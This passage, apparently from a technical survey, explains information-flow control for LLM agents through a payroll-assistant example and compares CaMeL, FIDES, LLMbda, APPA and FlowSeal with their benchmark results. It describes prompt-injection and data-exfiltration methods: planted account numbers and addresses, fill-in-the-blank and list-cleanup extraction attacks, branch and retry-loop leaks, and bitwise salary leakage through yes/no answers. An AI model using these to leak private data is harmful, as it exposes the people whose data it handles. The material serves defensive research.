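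Garby and colleagues also proved that half the total difference between the two sets is never more than the average chance of not finishing. In the first example, both numbers are 0.25. The allowance matters for agents because LLMbda stops a run when it refuses an action. The theorem therefore permits an outsider who expects an email and doesn't get one to learn something about the salaries.

### Labels as a safe approximation

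*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) describes the standard way to enforce a stricter rule instead of noninterference. Every value carries a label, and an order on the labels, written ⊑, determines where information may flow. With two labels, public ⊑ secret means that public data may flow into secret places but not the reverse. When a program computes a value from two others, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest label at or above both. Public ⊔ secret is secret, so a sum that includes one secret salary is secret.

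A label can also be the set of people who may read a value, as in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). The join of two labels is then their intersection, so if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both.

These labels describe confidentiality. Integrity labels describe how far to trust a value and follow the same pattern, with trusted ⊑ untrusted, so a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). Integrity matters for outgoing data because an attacker who can't read the salaries may still be able to choose where they go. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. The agent can follow exactly the steps the user wanted and still pay the attacker. Similarly,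 a planted address for the auditor could make the agent send the salaries to the attacker.

The hard step is tracking labels through the language model. Ordinary code shows which inputs a result depends on, but nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced a reply. Costa and colleagues therefore give the reply the join of the labels of everything in the model's context, including the descriptions of its tools. Even "thank you for your letter" becomes secret if the salary table was in the context. This is safe but often too strict. They mention a more permissive method that looks for a smaller set of messages sufficient for a comparable reply, then regenerates the reply from those messages alone, so that it carries only their labels.

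### One model call and one email

Suppose the payroll manager asks the assistant to answer a supplier. The assistant has also read the salary table, perhaps for an earlier question. Its context and its reply have these labels:

```
manager's request    trusted      anyone may read it
salary table         trusted      manager, director
supplier's email     untrusted    manager, supplier
model's reply        untrusted    manager
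```

The software computes the last line without looking at the text of the reply. One input is untrusted, so the reply is too, and the manager is the only person on all three lists of readers.

Costa and colleagues describe two checks that the software can make before a tool call. The confidentiality check requires every recipient to be a permitted reader. The supplier is not a permitted reader, so the software blocks the email whether it proposes 8:42 or 9:15. The integrity check requires consequential actions, such as sending email, to depend only on trusted data.

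The confidentiality check alone would stop this leak even if a prompt injection in the supplier's email had taken over the model, though the injection could still make the assistant send nonsense to the manager. The integrity check alone would protect the salaries much less. Without the supplier's email, everything in the context would be trusted, and the assistant could send the table to the supplier by mistake.

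The labels also block a harmless email. The finance director may read the salaries but is not a permitted reader of the supplier's email, so the software won't send the director a reply based on both. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that people may have shared the email more widely.

Girrens and Wang's system closes a gap in the reading rule by saving each result with its label, so a salary that the assistant writes down on Monday is still labeled secret on Tuesday. Within a single conversation, though, these simple labels add little to the reading rule, because every reply after the assistant reads the table carries the table's label.

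### Keeping the salaries away from the planner

The remedy is to keep the table out of the context of the model that decides what to do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which does this with two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement. A privileged model reads only the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes a complete plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts information from emails and documents but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that checks these records and allows or refuses the call.

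If the manager asks the agent to email the director a payroll summary and fetch a page from a travel site, the plan reads the table, has the quarantined model summarise it, emails the summary and fetches the page. The privileged model wrote the web address before the plan read the table, so the address can't contain a salary, and the interpreter can allow the fetch, which the reading rule would have blocked.

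An injection in a document can't change the plan, but it can change the values that the quarantined model returns, so CaMeL also tracks those values. Its protection against such changes depends on its policies. Girrens and Wang note that these policies can express more than an order on labels can, but that somebody has to write each one correctly. CaMeL also has no soundness theorem, and its designers listed formalising it as further work.

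Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole plan before it runs. Their tool turns the plan into a finite-state machine and searches it for a path that breaks a rule, such as a message to a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. The machine can repeat each loop any number of times, so the tool may reject safe plans.

Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, makes its decisions step by step. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents. The model can also have a quarantined model work on the contents, or open the variable, which raises the label of its own context. FIDES can therefore handle tasks in which the next step depends on what a document contains, but a raised label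 permits fewer actions afterwards. FIDES can also make an exception for very small values, such as a yes or no.

Costa and colleagues claim a guarantee called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It requires that outsiders observe no difference when the steps of a run stay fixed and only the secret data passing through them changes. This rules out copying a salary into an email. However, it allows the assistant to send a supplier one public brochure if a salary is above 90,000 and another if it is not. Neither brochure's content depends on the salary, but the choice between them can reveal whether the salary is above 90,000.

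Costa and colleagues accept this because they think full noninterference would forbid nearly every outward call after the agent reads a secret. Their definition also assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and it excludes timing and network packet length.

Microsoft has since built FIDES into its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. In an example from Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), a planted instruction gets an agent to read a file of passwords and keys. The file's contents are private, so the software blocks the agent from posting them in a public comment. The software treats unlabelled data from a tool as trusted and public, so the agent may send the output of a new, unlabelled payroll tool anywhere. The operator can also have the software ask a person to approve a blocked call instead of refusing it, and the guarantee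 then depends on that person's judgment.

In the research version, the user's own messages are public by default. If a manager types a salary into a request, the assistant is allowed to repeat it unless somebody changes that default.

### A branch not taken and a loop nobody tracks

Garby and colleagues found two ways for data to get past CaMeL's tracking. Both work because CaMeL follows data through a single run, so it misses leaks that can only be found by comparing two runs.

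A program can leak secret information through a branch it doesn't take. Suppose a plan sets a public flag to "high" and changes it to "low" only if a secret salary is below 90,000. If the salary is below 90,000, the change happens inside a branch that depends on a secret, so the interpreter marks the flag as secret. Otherwise, the branch never runs and the flag stays public. The plan may then send an email that depends on the flag, even though the flag is "high" only because of the salary. A monitor that labels values only when the program changes them doesn't label the flag as secret in this case. Fenton described this problem in 1974, and Garby and colleagues found it in CaMeL's interpreter.

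The second concerns the Python loop around the interpreter, which asks for another attempt when a plan fails, perhaps because a policy blocked it. CaMeL does not track information through this loop, so each attempt starts with no record of what influenced earlier ones. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt may depend on a secret, such as a salary. One such signal would be tolerable, and termination-insensitive guarantees permit it, but each new attempt can leak another until the loop has the whole salary. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that later attempts depend on earlier errors, and they censor the error messages, but Garby and colleagues point out that this comes with no formal guarantee.

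Either leak requires a plan designed to leak, and CaMeL's planner does not normally read an attacker's text, so an operator who trusts the planning model may reasonably worry more about other things. But a proof that holds for any model has to rule out such plans.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose exceptions and dynamic types make it hard to determine where information flows. Girrens and Wang use a much smaller planning language and check the whole plan before it runs, so their checker can account for every branch, including those a particular run would skip.

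### What LLMbda proves

LLMbda instead stops the run. It labels the conversation with the model as well as every value, and it refuses when a program inside a branch that depends on a salary tries to add a message to a public conversation. Raising the conversation's label at that point would not be enough, because the label would stay public in the run that skips the branch. The salary can still affect whether the run finishes, but the retry loop is now part of the program, and LLMbda tracks what passes through it.

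A programmer can use two LLMbda commands to create the division into a privileged and a quarantined model, which is not built in. One command opens a temporary copy of the conversation and the other clears it. If the model replies with code, LLMbda runs that code under the label of the conversation that produced it, so code that a model writes after reading the salaries can produce only secret results.

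The main theorem is that every LLMbda program that never relabels untrusted data as trusted (endorsement) satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. A second theorem is that the confidentiality guarantee holds even with endorsement, so a program can't release a salary by marking a document as trusted.

The proof uses a second interpreter that skips every computation as soon as its label becomes secret and returns an empty value instead. This interpreter produces each public result at least as often as the real one, because skipping work can only help a run finish. Its results are the same for any two salary tables, because it never uses the salaries. Its probabilities also add up to at most 1. They therefore serve as the third set of probabilities that the definition of compatibility requires.

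Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. They also proved that the interpreter that runs the agent matches the mathematical definition of the language. The theorems do not depend on the code that turns the model's text into a program, whereas Moon and Varshney had to trust the corresponding step.

The proof assumes that each model reply is a random draw whose probabilities depend only on the conversation so far. If a provider's service remembered earlier conversations, a salary from a quarantined conversation could influence a reply in a public one, and the theorem would not apply. The proof does not cover the code that contacts the provider, and the theorem does not count the text sent to the provider as something outsiders observe.

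Tools and data sources also have to be part of the LLMbda program, which Garby and colleagues describe as a limitation. Real mail servers and payroll databases are outside the program. Whoever writes the tools must still label the salaries correctly and place a check before every operation that sends data out.

### Results on simulated banking tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, with prompt injections planted in the data. Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent called Randori on its banking part, which has 16 tasks and nine attacks. They ran all 144 combinations three times with each of three models, and two attacks succeeded in the 1,296 runs.

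Both successful attacks involved GPT-5.2 and the same combination of user task and attack. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent request. Randori's plan had endorsed the file, so the labels did not prevent the attack. Without endorsement, the attack fails, but the agent also cannot make the genuine payment.

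The total overstates how well the labels were tested. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool that the plan for the user's task would never call, so writing the plan first is generally enough to stop it. The labels were needed in the other 47. Even a perfect record on 47 combinations shows only, at 95% confidence, that a model resists at least 92.4% of such attacks. Writing the plan first can also fail. In two CaMeL runs without policy checks, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions, and the privileged model wrote a plan that could call any tool the file named, which gave the attacker's file the same power as the user.

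The label checks prevent many legitimate tasks as well. The table gives the share of banking tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Agent and model | Checks off | Checks on | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% | Costa and colleagues |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% | Costa and colleagues |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% | Garby and colleagues |
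| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% | Garby and colleagues |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | always on | 75.0% | Garby and colleagues |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | always on | 64.6% | Garby and colleagues |

With its checks on, CaMeL completed the task in 18 of 48 runs with either model, down from 32 and 34 without them. It resisted every attack in the runs that finished, but some of the attacked runs did not finish. Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with checks, but the comparison favours Randori because its policies are less strict and its plans may endorse data. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, Randori with MiMo-v2.5 dropped from 31 to 26 of 48. The margins of error are also large because there were only 16 different tasks. They are about 19 points either way for Randori with GPT-5.2 and 27 for CaMeL with checks.

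Costa and colleagues' checks stopped every real attack in their AgentDojo tests, while 152 attacks succeeded against the simple agent, which lacked the checks. This result should also be discounted somewhat, because they marked as untrusted exactly those fields that at least one of the benchmark's attacks uses, and an operator has to label data without knowing where an attack will come from.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will reduce usefulness less as models get better at planning and writing code. That seems right for failures caused by clumsy plans, and FIDES improved when Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a stronger reasoning model. But a better model can't help where the policy forbids what the task requires. With its checks on, CaMeL completed the same number of tasks with GPT-5.2 as with MiMo-v2.5.

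Integrity checks cause much of the loss in task completion, which matters to an operator who mainly wants to keep salary data from leaking. In Girrens and Wang's tests on AgentDojo, label checks cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly by rejecting plans that used outside data in protected actions. In the travel part of Costa and colleagues' tests, many tools needed only the confidentiality check, and the simple agent scored about the same with checks (73%) as without (70%).

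Those travel tasks never required the agent to send private data to someone not entitled to read it. The payroll assistant's job includes sending the auditor a total, which the software treats as that kind of disclosure. The total carries the combined label of every salary in it, and the auditor is not permitted to read any of those salaries.

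## Permitting the release of some protected data

Noninterference forbids the one email that the operator wants, because the auditor's total depends on every salary. The rule therefore needs an exception for declassification, the deliberate, authorised release of information derived from secret data. The difficulty is releasing the total without revealing other facts about salaries.

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands classify such exceptions by what information a system releases, who releases it, where in the system the release happens, and when. The payroll assistant might be allowed to release the sum of the salary column, on the finance director's authority, through the summing tool, after each monthly payroll run.

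### Writing the exception down

The "what" needs only a small change to noninterference. Let total(s) be the sum of all the salaries in table s. Let Aud(s, x) be everything the auditor observes, and Rest(s, x) everything other outsiders observe. The exception then has two parts:

*For all s, s′ and x, if total(s) = total(s′), then Aud(s, x) = Aud(s′, x).*

*For all s, s′ and x, Rest(s, x) = Rest(s′, x).*

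The line about Rest is plain noninterference. The line about Aud lets the auditor's observations depend on the total of the salaries but on nothing else about them. If the model's output is random, the equations compare probabilities, as before.

Suppose a company's two employees earn 84,200 and 91,500 in one table and 84,300 and 91,400 in another. Both tables add up to 175,700, so the auditor has to observe the same thing in both cases. An email that gives the total passes, but it fails if it also proposes a meeting at 8:42 with one table and 8:43 with the other.

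It matters that total(s) refers to the original table. In a report on declassification, the Mobius consortium, a European research project on software security, asked whether computing an average salary could release individual salaries. It can, if the policy only checks which tool produced the number, as in Agenra's example. If the assistant can edit a copy of the table before the summing tool runs, it can replace all five hundred salaries with one colleague's, and the tool will return five hundred times that colleague's pay. Such a policy would allow the assistant to send this number, but the condition on Aud forbids it, because two tables with the same true total can contain different salaries for that colleague.

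An attacker who can't read the salaries may still be able to steer the release, for example with a planted email that asks for the total of a department with one member. Zdancewic and Myers proposed robust declassification to rule this out. Let a and a′ be two texts that the attacker might plant, and hold everything else the assistant receives fixed. Roughly, the requirement is:

*For all s, s′, a and a′, if Out(s, a) = Out(s′, a), then Out(s, a′) = Out(s′, a′).*

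If outsiders can't tell two salary tables apart when the attacker plants a, they must still be unable to when the attacker plants a′ instead. Checking this requires comparing four runs, whereas noninterference compares two. The request for the one-person department breaks the rule, because two tables with the same company total look identical to the auditor until that request arrives.

Robustness also covers whether a release happens. If a planted email can make the assistant send the total when it otherwise would not, the attacker has influenced the release. The condition on Aud permits such a release, since the auditor still learns only the total.

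### Two permitted totals that reveal a salary

In March the assistant sends the auditor a monthly payroll total of 500,000. One person joins the company, nobody else's pay changes, and the April total is 507,000. The auditor subtracts and learns that the new employee earns 7,000 a month, even though each release was allowed, nobody attacked the system, and the software worked correctly.

The formal exception doesn't prevent this. Once it covers both months, it lets the auditor's observations depend on both totals, and the new salary can be calculated from them. A policy that permits releasing f and releasing g also permits releasing both, and together they can reveal something that neither reveals alone. The writer of the exception therefore has to consider releases together. The writer also has to consider what the recipient already knows. For example, an auditor who knew every salary but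 one could calculate the last from a single total.

A common precaution is to release only results that draw on a minimum number of people. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, enforce such rules inside the database with a policy language called FlowGuard. When a member of the public requests a result, one of their example rules drops any row that draws on fewer than three people. FlowGuard rewrites each query to also count the people behind each row, so the rule applies to any query an agent writes. In early tests on standard benchmarks, most queries took almost no extra time. The overhead was at least ten times smaller than with methods that first record which inputs each result came from.

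This rule would stop a "total" of one person's pay, but it would allow the March and April totals, which each cover far more than three people. Totals can also reveal a salary when no group is simply another group plus one person. Suppose the assistant releases the total for every group of three in a team of four: 18,000, 17,000, 16,000 and 15,000. Each salary is counted in three of these totals, so their sum, 66,000, is three times the team's total pay, and the team's total pay is 22,000. The colleague missing from the 15,000 group must earn 7,000, and the same subtraction gives the other three salaries.

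Summers and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of queries can break a policy that no single query breaks, and list this as an open research problem. An exact test exists for plain totals of unchanging salaries. Write each released total as a row of 0s and 1s that marks whose pay it includes. If the recipient knows nothing else, the totals determine a person's salary exactly when some weighted sum of the rows has a 1 for that person and 0 for everyone else. The March row is (1, …, 1, 0) and the April row is (1, …, 1, 1), so April minus March is (0, …, 0, 1), which reveals the last person's salary. Software could run this test before every release if it kept all the earlier rows. It would still miss approximate disclosures, such as a difference that gives the combined pay of two new colleagues.

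### When labels only rise

Agents also need exceptions for work that doesn't involve auditors, because their labels accumulate restrictions. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with labels for readers and trust like those in FIDES. Everything the agent reads either leaves the agent's label unchanged or makes it stricter. If the software blocks an email because the recipient is not a permitted reader, reading more cannot unblock it, because reading never adds a permitted reader.

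In one of their test tasks, a user asks the agent to confirm that an employee's HR record is on file, and then to email all staff that "The scheduled corporate update is complete." The user dictated that sentence, and it contains nothing from the record, but a check based on labels blocks the email because the agent has read a confidential file. Under such a check, an agent that reads private or untrusted material all day will soon be unable to do much.

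APPA responds to a blocked action with a list of ways to make it acceptable. The agent may be able to complete a missing step, such as logging a legal clearance before it sends contract terms, or pass the data through an approved tool that removes personal details. An authority, which can be a fixed rule, a person or another model, can also approve the exact call that was blocked, within limits the operator set beforehand. This approval doesn't change the labels, so the next email needs its own approval.

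The agent can also avoid the problem by reading the record in a branch, a temporary copy of the conversation. Reading the record raises the branch's label but not the original's, and the software discards the branch afterwards. The branch can't return free text, only an answer in a format that the original conversation fixed in advance, such as yes or no, a number within set bounds, or a choice from a list. For the HR task it would return "yes".

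The format limits how much a branch can return but doesn't constrain what the answer means. A hijacked branch can give a false answer, and a number with generous bounds can hold a salary. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore let the operator's policy determine the answer's label. If that label is lower than the branch's own, the policy has declassified information, and the format check is no evidence that declassifying it was wise.

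APPA checks each call against the label that the call would produce, because some tools read and send in one step. Suppose a tool fetches a confidential file and mails it to an outside lawyer. A check against the label as it stood before the call would find nothing wrong, and the file would already have been sent by the time the label rose.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office scenarios. Three models completed 87% to 91% of the tasks, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. With one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without branches, and to 35% when the agent got no list of remedies. Since the policy stayed the same, this is fairly good evidence that the branches and the list of remedies, rather than a lax policy, account for the high completion rate.

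Kravchenko and colleagues' comparison with FIDES is less informative, because they wrote both the scenarios and the FIDES policies, and those policies had no rules for several of the constraints that the scenarios test. Two versions of FIDES completed 36% to 46% of the tasks and let 26% to 35% of attacks succeed. On AgentThreatBench, a benchmark by other people, APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks, and again no attack succeeded, in 720 runs. The two sets of runs repeat only 44 task designs, so they support a weaker conclusion than 1,320 independent tests would. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a message that fails the label check goes out only with a recorded approval for that exact message, but they don't claim noninterference.

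### Approving one exact message

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for long-running agents that binds a person's approval of a release to even more details: the agent process, the recipient, the exact contents, the versions of the source data, their labels and a deadline. If the assistant changes a digit of the total, or someone edits the salary table before the email goes out, the approval is no longer valid. Each approval can be used only once, and the salaries keep their label afterwards. The model's memory tools have no option for lowering a label.

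If the connection drops while the assistant is sending the total, and nobody knows whether the email arrived, Agent libOS and Agenra both treat the approval as used. APPA's log records only the sends that a tool reported as successful, so a rule that allows a single release could allow another one after an unclear failure, as Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge. If the salary table has changed in the meantime, the second email may contain a new total, and an auditor who received both emails could subtract one total from the other to find the size of the change.

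In Zhang's 33 tests, all 119 effects that occurred were authorised, and the gate refused nothing that it should have allowed. A script chose the actions, so the tests show that the gate works as designed, but not how a model would behave behind it. Zhang does not prove a noninterference theorem.

An exact approval doesn't prevent the leak from the March and April totals either. The person approving the April email sees the right figure and the right auditor, and has no reason to object unless they also see the March figure. A rule about earlier releases can help. APPA can require that no release of a given kind has already happened, which would block the April total entirely.

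Saved data raises the same issue over longer periods. Girrens and Wang's system saves labels along with data and shows the planning model only a description of each stored item. The assistant can thus plan on Tuesday to use salaries saved on Monday without exposing the planner to them. In a version of the AgentDojo benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, the agent with label checks on retrieved the earlier result it needed in 89.9% of the cases where it had saved one. But the checks cut task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs with the checks and 0.3% without them, so the test shows the drop in task completion much more clearly than the security benefit.

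Their system has no command for lowering a label, so a payroll total would stay as secret as the salaries it was computed from. For trust labels, they suggest adding narrow exceptions that take effect only after an explicit check.

### Exceptions for trust and for small values

Such exceptions are a form of endorsement. Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that replies to incoming email. A quarantined model sorts each email into one of a few categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject of its reply. The mail tool requires a trusted subject, but the category depends on an untrusted email, so the program has to endorse the category. With n categories, an attacker who writes the email can influence the subject by at most log₂ n bits (2 bits for four categories). If the model could return any text, the attacker could write the whole subject line.

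The proof that endorsement can't release a secret in LLMbda also works with secrecy and trust exchanged, so one could add a declassification command without losing the guarantee about trust. But the theorem would then guarantee nothing about secrecy, so the payroll assistant's operator would have to show by other means that the command releases only the total.

FIDES makes an exception for very small values because they carry little influence, which is also why a short list of categories is fairly safe to endorse. Garby and colleagues object that nobody looking at a particular run can tell whether such a value was the intended exception or a leak. Repeated yes-or-no answers can also reveal a person's whole salary. The evaluation of FIDES was run with this exception turned off.

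### Norms about who may tell whom

A secrecy level often fails to describe what people want. A payroll department may send someone's salary to the tax office but not to a colleague, and the employee may give the same figure to a bank when applying for a loan. Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, argues that people care most about whether information flows appropriately, not simply about restricting it. That view underlies contextual integrity, the theory behind the five-part checklist that Fu and colleagues use.

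Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned part of this theory into a logic. Its norms can allow or forbid a transfer, and they can refer to earlier and later actions. Barth and colleagues found it expressive enough for many of the privacy requirements in US laws on health records, children's online data and financial data. In that style, the auditor's exception could be:

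*The assistant may send message m to q if q is the company's auditor, m contains only the payroll total, the finance director has approved the total, and no such message has gone out in the past twelve months.*

This adds the terms that the operator's original sentence left out. A monitor can check the approval and the twelve months using a log. A yearly total also makes subtraction less revealing in a company where many people join and leave, though not in one that hires only one person that year.

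Norms about later actions are harder to enforce. The operator might want the auditor to delete the figure after the audit, but no check made when the message is sent can ensure that, so the requirement belongs in a contract. The phrase "contains only the payroll total" also still needs a definition. The norm determines who may receive the total and when, while the condition on Aud determines whether a message reveals anything more.

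### Letting a model apply the norms

An operator could also write the norms into the prompt and let the language model apply them. This approach is far more flexible than a formula, since a model can handle cases that nobody foresaw. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested how well it works when an outsider tries to get the data through misleading requests, without prompt injection.

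One defence in their tests is a prompt that takes the model through fixed steps. When somebody requests information about a person, the model must check who is asking, ask that person for consent, and wait for a reply. Earlier attacks, such as faking the consent, had extracted only 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items. Shim and colleagues' own attacks did much better because they don't look like requests for information:

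- The attacker shares a document with a blank section for the agent to fill in. This extracted 52.2% of the items.
- The attacker shares a list of true and false entries and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The entries that remain are true. This extracted 75.6%.
- The attacker asks by email for the one-word reply "completed", while a shared page tells the agent to write the details there. This extracted 43.8%.

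A supplier could use the list attack on the payroll assistant by sending it a list of guessed salaries to "clean up". The assistant would never write a salary, but its deletions would depend on the salary table, so they are a leak under noninterference. These results come from DeepSeek-V3.2, and newer models may well be harder to fool. But the attacker would still write much of the text that the model uses to judge whether a disclosure is taking place.

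Shim and colleagues' alternative, FlowSeal, makes that judgement outside the conversation. Software intercepts every attempt to write or share something, and tracks the protected records that the agent has read. If the recipient isn't already approved, a separate model receives only those records and the proposed output, and returns "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". With FlowSeal, the three attacks extracted 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2% of the items. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence.

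The software guarantees that the check takes place, but FlowSeal still depends on a second model to tell harmless messages from harmful ones. The confidentiality theorem does not cover cases where that model wrongly answers "SAFE". Shim and colleagues also tried replacing the model's answer with a fixed one. When the answer was always "BLOCKED", the document attack extracted 1.3% of the items, but the agent completed no harmless tasks. When it was always "SAFE", the attack extracted 24.9% of the items and the agent completed 79.4% of the harmless tasks.

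FlowSeal also did badly on cases like the auditor's. When the person concerned was willing to consent and sharing was the right outcome, the agent disclosed only 32.7% of the authorised items, while the prompt-based defences disclosed 61.0% to 85.6%. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often.

The payroll total doesn't need a model's judgement, because ordinary code can add up the whole table, put the figure into a fixed email and check the log for earlier releases. Many other releases can't be produced by a formula. In one Bench-Corp task, the agent must summarise a whistleblower's complaint while keeping the complainant anonymous. Whether a detail identifies the complainant depends on what the supervisor reading the summary already knows, which isn't in the file.

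## Limits on how much can leak

An operator who can't specify which facts a message may reveal can still limit how much it reveals. The limit can't be zero if an agent that has read the secret makes any choice that outsiders can observe. Suppose the payroll assistant may send a supplier only one fixed sentence, "Your invoice has arrived." The sentence contains no salary, but the assistant could leak whether a certain colleague earns more than 90,000 by sending it only if that is true. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) accepts one bit as a floor, since an agent can always leak that much by sending or not sending. A specification can therefore set a maximum number of bits instead of requiring zero.

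### Measuring a leak in bits

Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), starts from the idea that an outsider's initial uncertainty about a secret equals the information leaked plus the uncertainty that remains. Let S be the secret, O what outsiders observe, and p(s) the probability, before they observe anything, that the secret is s. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy:

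*H(S) is the sum over all s of p(s) × log₂(1/p(s)).*

If a salary S is equally likely to be any of 131,072 figures, its entropy H(S) is 17 bits. The Shannon leakage is H(S) − H(S|O), where H(S|O) is the average entropy that remains after outsiders observe O.

Smith objects that this average can make a dangerous program look safe. For example, two programs might each handle a random 64-bit key. Program A releases the whole key if its last three bits are all 0, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise releases nothing useful. Program B always releases the last nine bits. The Shannon leakage is about 8.2 bits for A and 9 bits for B, so B looks slightly worse, even though an outsider who sees its output has only a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance of guessing the whole key.

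Smith's alternative measures that chance directly. Let V(S) be the largest p(s), which is the outsider's chance of guessing the secret in one try, and let V(S|O) be the average chance after observing O. The min-entropy leakage is:

*log₂(V(S|O) / V(S)).*

Each leaked bit then doubles the chance of a correct guess. By this measure A leaks about 61 bits and B still leaks 9. A program that always released all but the last three bits would also score 61, although it never reveals the whole key, so a single number can't describe every threat.

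### Counting outcomes

Suppose outsiders can observe at most k different outcomes, and let p(o|s) be the probability of outcome o when the secret is s. After observing o, an outsider does best to guess the s with the largest p(s) × p(o|s). Therefore:

*V(S|O) = the sum over all o of the largest p(s) × p(o|s).*

Each of the k terms is at most V(S), because no p(s) is larger than V(S) and no p(o|s) is larger than 1, so V(S|O) is at most k × V(S). Dividing by V(S) and taking the logarithm shows that the leakage is at most log₂ k bits. This limit holds however the agent chooses its outputs, even if the model is random or hijacked. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves the same limit for Shannon leakage, which can't exceed the entropy of the output, itself at most log₂ k.

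If each of n rounds has k possible outcomes, an outsider can observe at most kⁿ sequences of outcomes, so at most n × log₂ k bits can leak. This limit holds even if the outsider chooses each question after reading the earlier answers. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) shows that one can fix the outsider's best plan for choosing questions and then count the sequences of answers that plan can produce.

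The count has to include everything outsiders can observe. If an email with fixed text can arrive in any minute of an eight-hour day, or not at all, there are 481 outcomes, which can carry 8.9 bits.

The limit can be far above the actual leakage. In an example from *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016), ten copies of a noisy channel together leak 0.13 bits, while a bound based on capacity is 4.1 bits. A more refined bound is 0.74 bits, but it requires the probabilities of the secrets and outputs, which nobody can supply for a hijacked model.

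### From one answer to a whole salary

A yes-or-no answer has two outcomes, so it leaks at most one bit. If someone checks one guess at a random 64-bit password, the answer raises their chance of guessing the password correctly from 1 in 2⁶⁴ to 1 in 2⁶³. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) calculates the Shannon leakage in this case as about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. A yes-or-no answer leaks a full bit only when yes and no are equally likely. One answer can reveal an entire secret if the secret is only one bit long, such as whether the company plans to dismiss a particular employee.

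Seventeen answers can distinguish 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possibilities, which is enough to identify any whole-number salary below 131,072. For a salary of 84,200, the questions might begin as follows:

- Is it at least 65,536? Yes.
- Is it at least 98,304? No.
- Is it at least 81,920? Yes.

Each answer halves the range, and after the seventeenth only one figure remains. An exception for small values, like the one in FIDES, therefore needs a limit on how often the agent can use it.

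The amount that can leak also depends on the type of question. Seventeen questions of the form "Is it exactly 84,200?" can distinguish only 18 outcomes, because each "no" rules out a single figure. Mestel proves that the capacity of every deterministic system with finitely many states grows either with the logarithm of the number of steps, as with exact guesses, or in proportion to the number of steps, as with comparisons. An efficient algorithm can determine which kind of growth a system has. The model's choices count as inputs to the system, so only the gate has to be deterministic. A gate that forwards the model's yes-or-no answers leaks in proportion to the number of answers.

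A limit below 17 bits can still give little protection. Ten answers narrow the salary to a band of 128, which for most purposes is as good as knowing it. Mestel cites a theorem for such partial successes: if guesses are scored from 0 to 1, by any rule, a channel with a capacity of b bits can raise the expected score by a factor of at most 2ᵇ. Without help, the chance of naming the right band is 1 in 1,024, and ten bits can raise it to certainty. Prior knowledge reduces the number of answers needed, so a colleague who knows that the salary is a whole number of thousands between 60,000 and 100,000 needs only six to find it exactly.

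A limit in bits cannot replace the auditor's exception either. If the payroll total can be any whole number up to 60 million, stating it takes about 26 bits. An allowance of 26 bits would let the total through, but the agent could instead use it to send one colleague's entire salary and half the bits of another's.

### What a network component can guarantee

Bytes sent, channel capacity and information about a particular secret are different quantities. A one-gigabyte upload of holiday photos could carry eight billion bits but may reveal nothing about anyone's pay. The 8:42 email is only a couple of dozen bytes long and can leak part of a salary.

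A verified network component could guarantee that no more than B bytes leave in a day. This is a safety property, and the component can enforce it by counting the bytes sent and refusing anything that would exceed B. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) classifies a limit on leaked information as a hyperproperty, so a monitor can't check it by measuring one run.

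If the component lets out one message a day, at a fixed time and with at most N bits, there are 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 1 possible messages, including the empty one. By the log₂ k bound, the day's leakage about any secret is then less than N + 1 bits. If the agent can also choose when to send or how many messages to send, the component has to fix those choices or include them when counting the possible outputs. It can't guarantee a lower figure for the salaries, because it can't tell which of the N bits depend on them.

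### Upload limits

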